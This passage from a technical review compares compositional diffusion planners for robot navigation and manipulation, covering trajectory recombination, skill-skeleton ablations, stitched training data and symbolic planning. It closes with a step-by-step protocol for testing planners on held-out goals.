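More data also leads to recombination. In the large maze, Eq-Net began to recombine at about 56 recordings, DiT at about 560 and the U-Net at about 5,600. As the datasets grew, the U-Net and DiT became more local late in denoising, with no change to their design. A claim that a planner reaches unseen goals is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the dataset.

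This may explain why earlier whole-trajectory planners seemed to recombine behaviours. Clark and Shkurti suggest that Diffuser and the Decision Diffuser were trained on thousands of trajectories in most tasks, which is usually enough. They add that the mazes in D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data, do not require joining trajectories, and that many experiments used short plans of 32 steps with replanning. Replanning recombines recordings by itself, because a planner that copies the trip from A towards E can stop at B, plan again from there and copy the second half of the trip to C.

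Clark and Shkurti tested only environments that they had designed to require recombination. Their planner used a fixed number of positions for each network and type of task, so the results cover new pairs and new combinations of sub-tasks but give little evidence about longer plans. A local model can also lose information that it needs later. They describe an experiment by another group in which a robot had to remember which slot a piece of fruit came from and recover when a person disturbed the task. A model with the full history copied its recordings, and a model with a short history recovered but forgot the slot. Adding the two models' scores, as in the composed score, gave a planner that remembered the slot and recovered.

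### How much the task skeleton contributes

The manipulation tests by Mishra and colleagues change the order of skills, so they show how much a planner depends on being told that order. GSC normally receives it as a task skeleton, while CDGS searches for it together with the continuous parameters. The table gives success rates over 50 trials per task. It also includes STAP, which here gets its skeletons from a symbolic search over a hand-written description of the skills.

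| Task | Skills | GSC, with skeleton | GSC, without | CDGS, no pruning | CDGS | STAP, symbolic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hook Reach 1 | 4 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Hook Reach 2 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Rearrangement Push 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Rearrangement Push 2 | 7 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Rearrangement Memory 1 | 4 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
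| Rearrangement Memory 2 | 7 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

(The figures 0.07 and 0.11 are not possible with 50 trials, so those two cells probably come from a different number of trials.)

Without the skeleton, GSC's success falls by 0.48 to 0.88. Part of this drop comes from a change of models, because GSC uses a specialised model for each skill when it has a skeleton and a single model for all skills when it doesn't. The comparison between GSC without a skeleton and CDGS is cleaner, since both use the same single model. Resampling and pruning in CDGS raise success from 0.18 to 0.64 on the first task and from 0.00 to 0.48 on the seven-skill Push task.

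CDGS recovers most of the skeleton's benefit on the two Push tasks and the first Hook Reach task, where its deficit against GSC with a skeleton is small enough to be due to chance. The deficit is much larger on the Memory tasks, where the robot has to put one cube exactly where another one stands. This is possibly because those plans consist mostly of picks and places, which can follow one another in many orders that each look valid locally.

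Mishra and colleagues also tried running the two best-rated chains of skills in the simulator at each step and continuing the search from the resulting states. This raised success from 0.48 to 0.62 on the seven-skill Push task and by 4 to 8 percentage points on the others, but success on the longer Memory task was still only 0.22.

STAP's search did well on Hook Reach and Push but never solved a Memory task. Mishra and colleagues explain that every placement on the table has the same symbolic effect, so the search cannot identify the sequence that puts the cube in the right spot. Skeletons from GPT-4.1, a language model given eleven worked examples, did no better, with success rates of 0.72 on the shorter Push task, 0.48 on the second Hook Reach task, and 0.06 or less on the other four.

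### Stitched data, symbolic planners and search

A planner can also obtain the missing structure before sampling, by training on longer trajectories made from the short ones. Chen, Hamed and colleagues (2026), in *Extendable Planning via Multiscale Diffusion*, take this approach, and they set out the details in an earlier version, *Extendable Long-Horizon Planning via Hierarchical Multiscale Diffusion* (2025). A diffusion model called the stitcher, trained on the short recordings, joins two of them as follows:

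1. Pick a source trajectory and cut it at a random point.
2. Generate a short bridge that starts where the source now ends.
3. Pick several candidate trajectories, each cut at a random starting point, and keep those that start within a set distance of some state on the bridge.
4. Choose one of them and generate the bridge again, this time fixing both ends.
5. Join the source, the bridge and the chosen trajectory, and use small learned models to estimate the actions and rewards.

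Five rounds give trajectories made of about six pieces if each round adds one original recording, or about 32 if each round joins the previous round's results to one another. Chen and colleagues then train a planner with several levels, because an ordinary Diffuser gets worse as trajectories lengthen. The top level plans a sparse list of subgoals, and the lower levels fill in the steps between them. Another small network predicts which level to start from, so that the planner does not take a detour to a nearby goal.

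The set distance in step 3 is the weak point. If a wall is 10 centimetres thick and the allowed distance is 15, two recordings on opposite sides count as close, and the new training data may contain a move through the wall. The planner would then learn that move as if it were real data, and a check based on the model's own probabilities would no longer flag it. Clark and Shkurti also point out that the number of possible joins often grows exponentially, so stitched data cannot cover them all.

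Another option is to leave the order of the skills to a symbolic planner. Quartey, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition*, train each skill as a diffusion or flow model that generates actions together with predicates, which are statements such as "the door is open" with a confidence between 0 and 1. A person writes down the conditions and effects of each skill in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. The robot then repeats this loop:

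1. An ordinary symbolic planner finds a sequence of skills that reaches the goal.
2. The first skill's model generates actions and predicted predicates, and the robot executes the first few actions.
3. The program treats every predicate with a confidence above 0.5 as true and checks whether the skill has had its intended effect.
4. When it has, or when the skill times out, the planner plans again from the updated predicates.

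*Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* tests a planner on goals that are parts of longer recorded tasks. In simulation, the recordings showed a task with two blocks, and the robot had to press a button to open a barrier and then push one block into place. When someone closed the barrier partway through, the program detected the change, reopened the barrier and finished. On a physical robot with recordings of packing four cubes, the same approach allows a request for only the red and yellow ones. Both results are demonstrations without success rates, and because each goal is part of a recorded task, it is easier than one that needs a longer plan. Generating actions and predicates together helped in the barrier task, where predicate accuracy was 94% against 79% for a separate predictor in one configuration. On two more realistic simulated tasks, it lowered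 the reward in three of four configurations.

For room D, a symbolic planner has the clear advantage that it can report when no sequence of skills in its description reaches the goal, whereas a diffusion sampler returns a plan regardless. But that report is only as reliable as the hand-written description, as STAP's failure on the Memory tasks shows.

Yoon, Cho and Ahn (2025), in *Compositional Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for Extendable Planning*, search over complete compositions of plans because an earlier tree search for diffusion planners worked only within single trajectories. Their method explores from several starting points in parallel and reuses a stored graph of plans to reduce computation.

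### Running a held-out-goal test

The test below works for any composed planner. It assumes that we have the recordings and can run the robot or a simulator.

The test should exclude any pair of start and goal that a single training recording already connects, meaning that the recording comes within the success radius of the start and later within the success radius of the goal. The search should cover whole recordings, not just their ends, because a recording that goes from door 1 past door 2 to door 3 solves three pairs (1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 1 to 3). If the planner trains on stitched data, the search should also cover that data, and the results should list the pairs that stitching has already solved, since success on those is evidence for the stitching and not for the sampler.

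**2. Checking that the pieces exist.** The tester divides the space into cells smaller than the thinnest wall and draws an arrow from one cell to the next wherever a recording contains that move. The smallest number of switches between recordings on any route from start to goal measures how much composition the goal needs. If there is no route, the goal belongs with room D in a separate test set. When the state includes many objects, cells are impractical, and a list of facts like Clark and Shkurti's can replace them.

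**3. Varying one thing at a time.** Evaluators can group goals by the number of switches and, within each group, by route length relative to the longest recording. If each switch succeeded independently 95% of the time, all eight switches in a plan would succeed 66% of the time. A much steeper fall in success suggests that early choices affect later ones. To test a new order of skills, evaluators can keep the objects and the length fixed and change only the order. To test a new combination of constraints, they can run the same goals with and without the added constraint, so that a lower success rate has a known cause.

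**4. The baselines should reveal whether the test is easy.** One should replay the recording that passes closest to the start and goal. If it succeeds often, the goals are not really new. A second should use the same network without composition, and a third should search the graph from step 2 to show how well simple stitching does. If the planner receives a skeleton, a plan length or a full goal state, it should also be tested with each of these removed, where possible. The GSC figures above show how much such help can raise a score.

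**5. Execution with and without replanning.** The first run executes each plan once, without replanning, and counts a success only if the robot reaches the goal and keeps to the constraints. Whether the plan was valid should be recorded separately, because a poor controller can make a good plan fail. A second run adds replanning, and both success rates should be reported. Replanning more than doubled CompDiffuser's success with the ant in the Giant maze, so reporting only the rate with replanning would credit composition with gains that came from replanning.

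**6. Unreachable goals need different scoring.** When a wall makes a goal unreachable, the planner should report that no plan exists. The evaluation should measure how often it does so and how often it instead returns a plan with an impossible transition. The evaluation should also measure how often the planner wrongly reports failure on reachable goals, because a planner that always reports failure would get a perfect score on the unreachable ones.

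**7. Number of distinct goals.** Twenty attempts at each of five pairs provide less evidence than one attempt at each of 100 pairs, because attempts at the same pair tend to succeed or fail together. With 50 independent trials, a measured success rate near 50% is uncertain by about plus or minus 14 percentage points. Reliably detecting a difference like that between 0.64 and 0.78 on the first Hook Reach task would take about 160 trials per method, or somewhat fewer if every method uses the same starting scenes.
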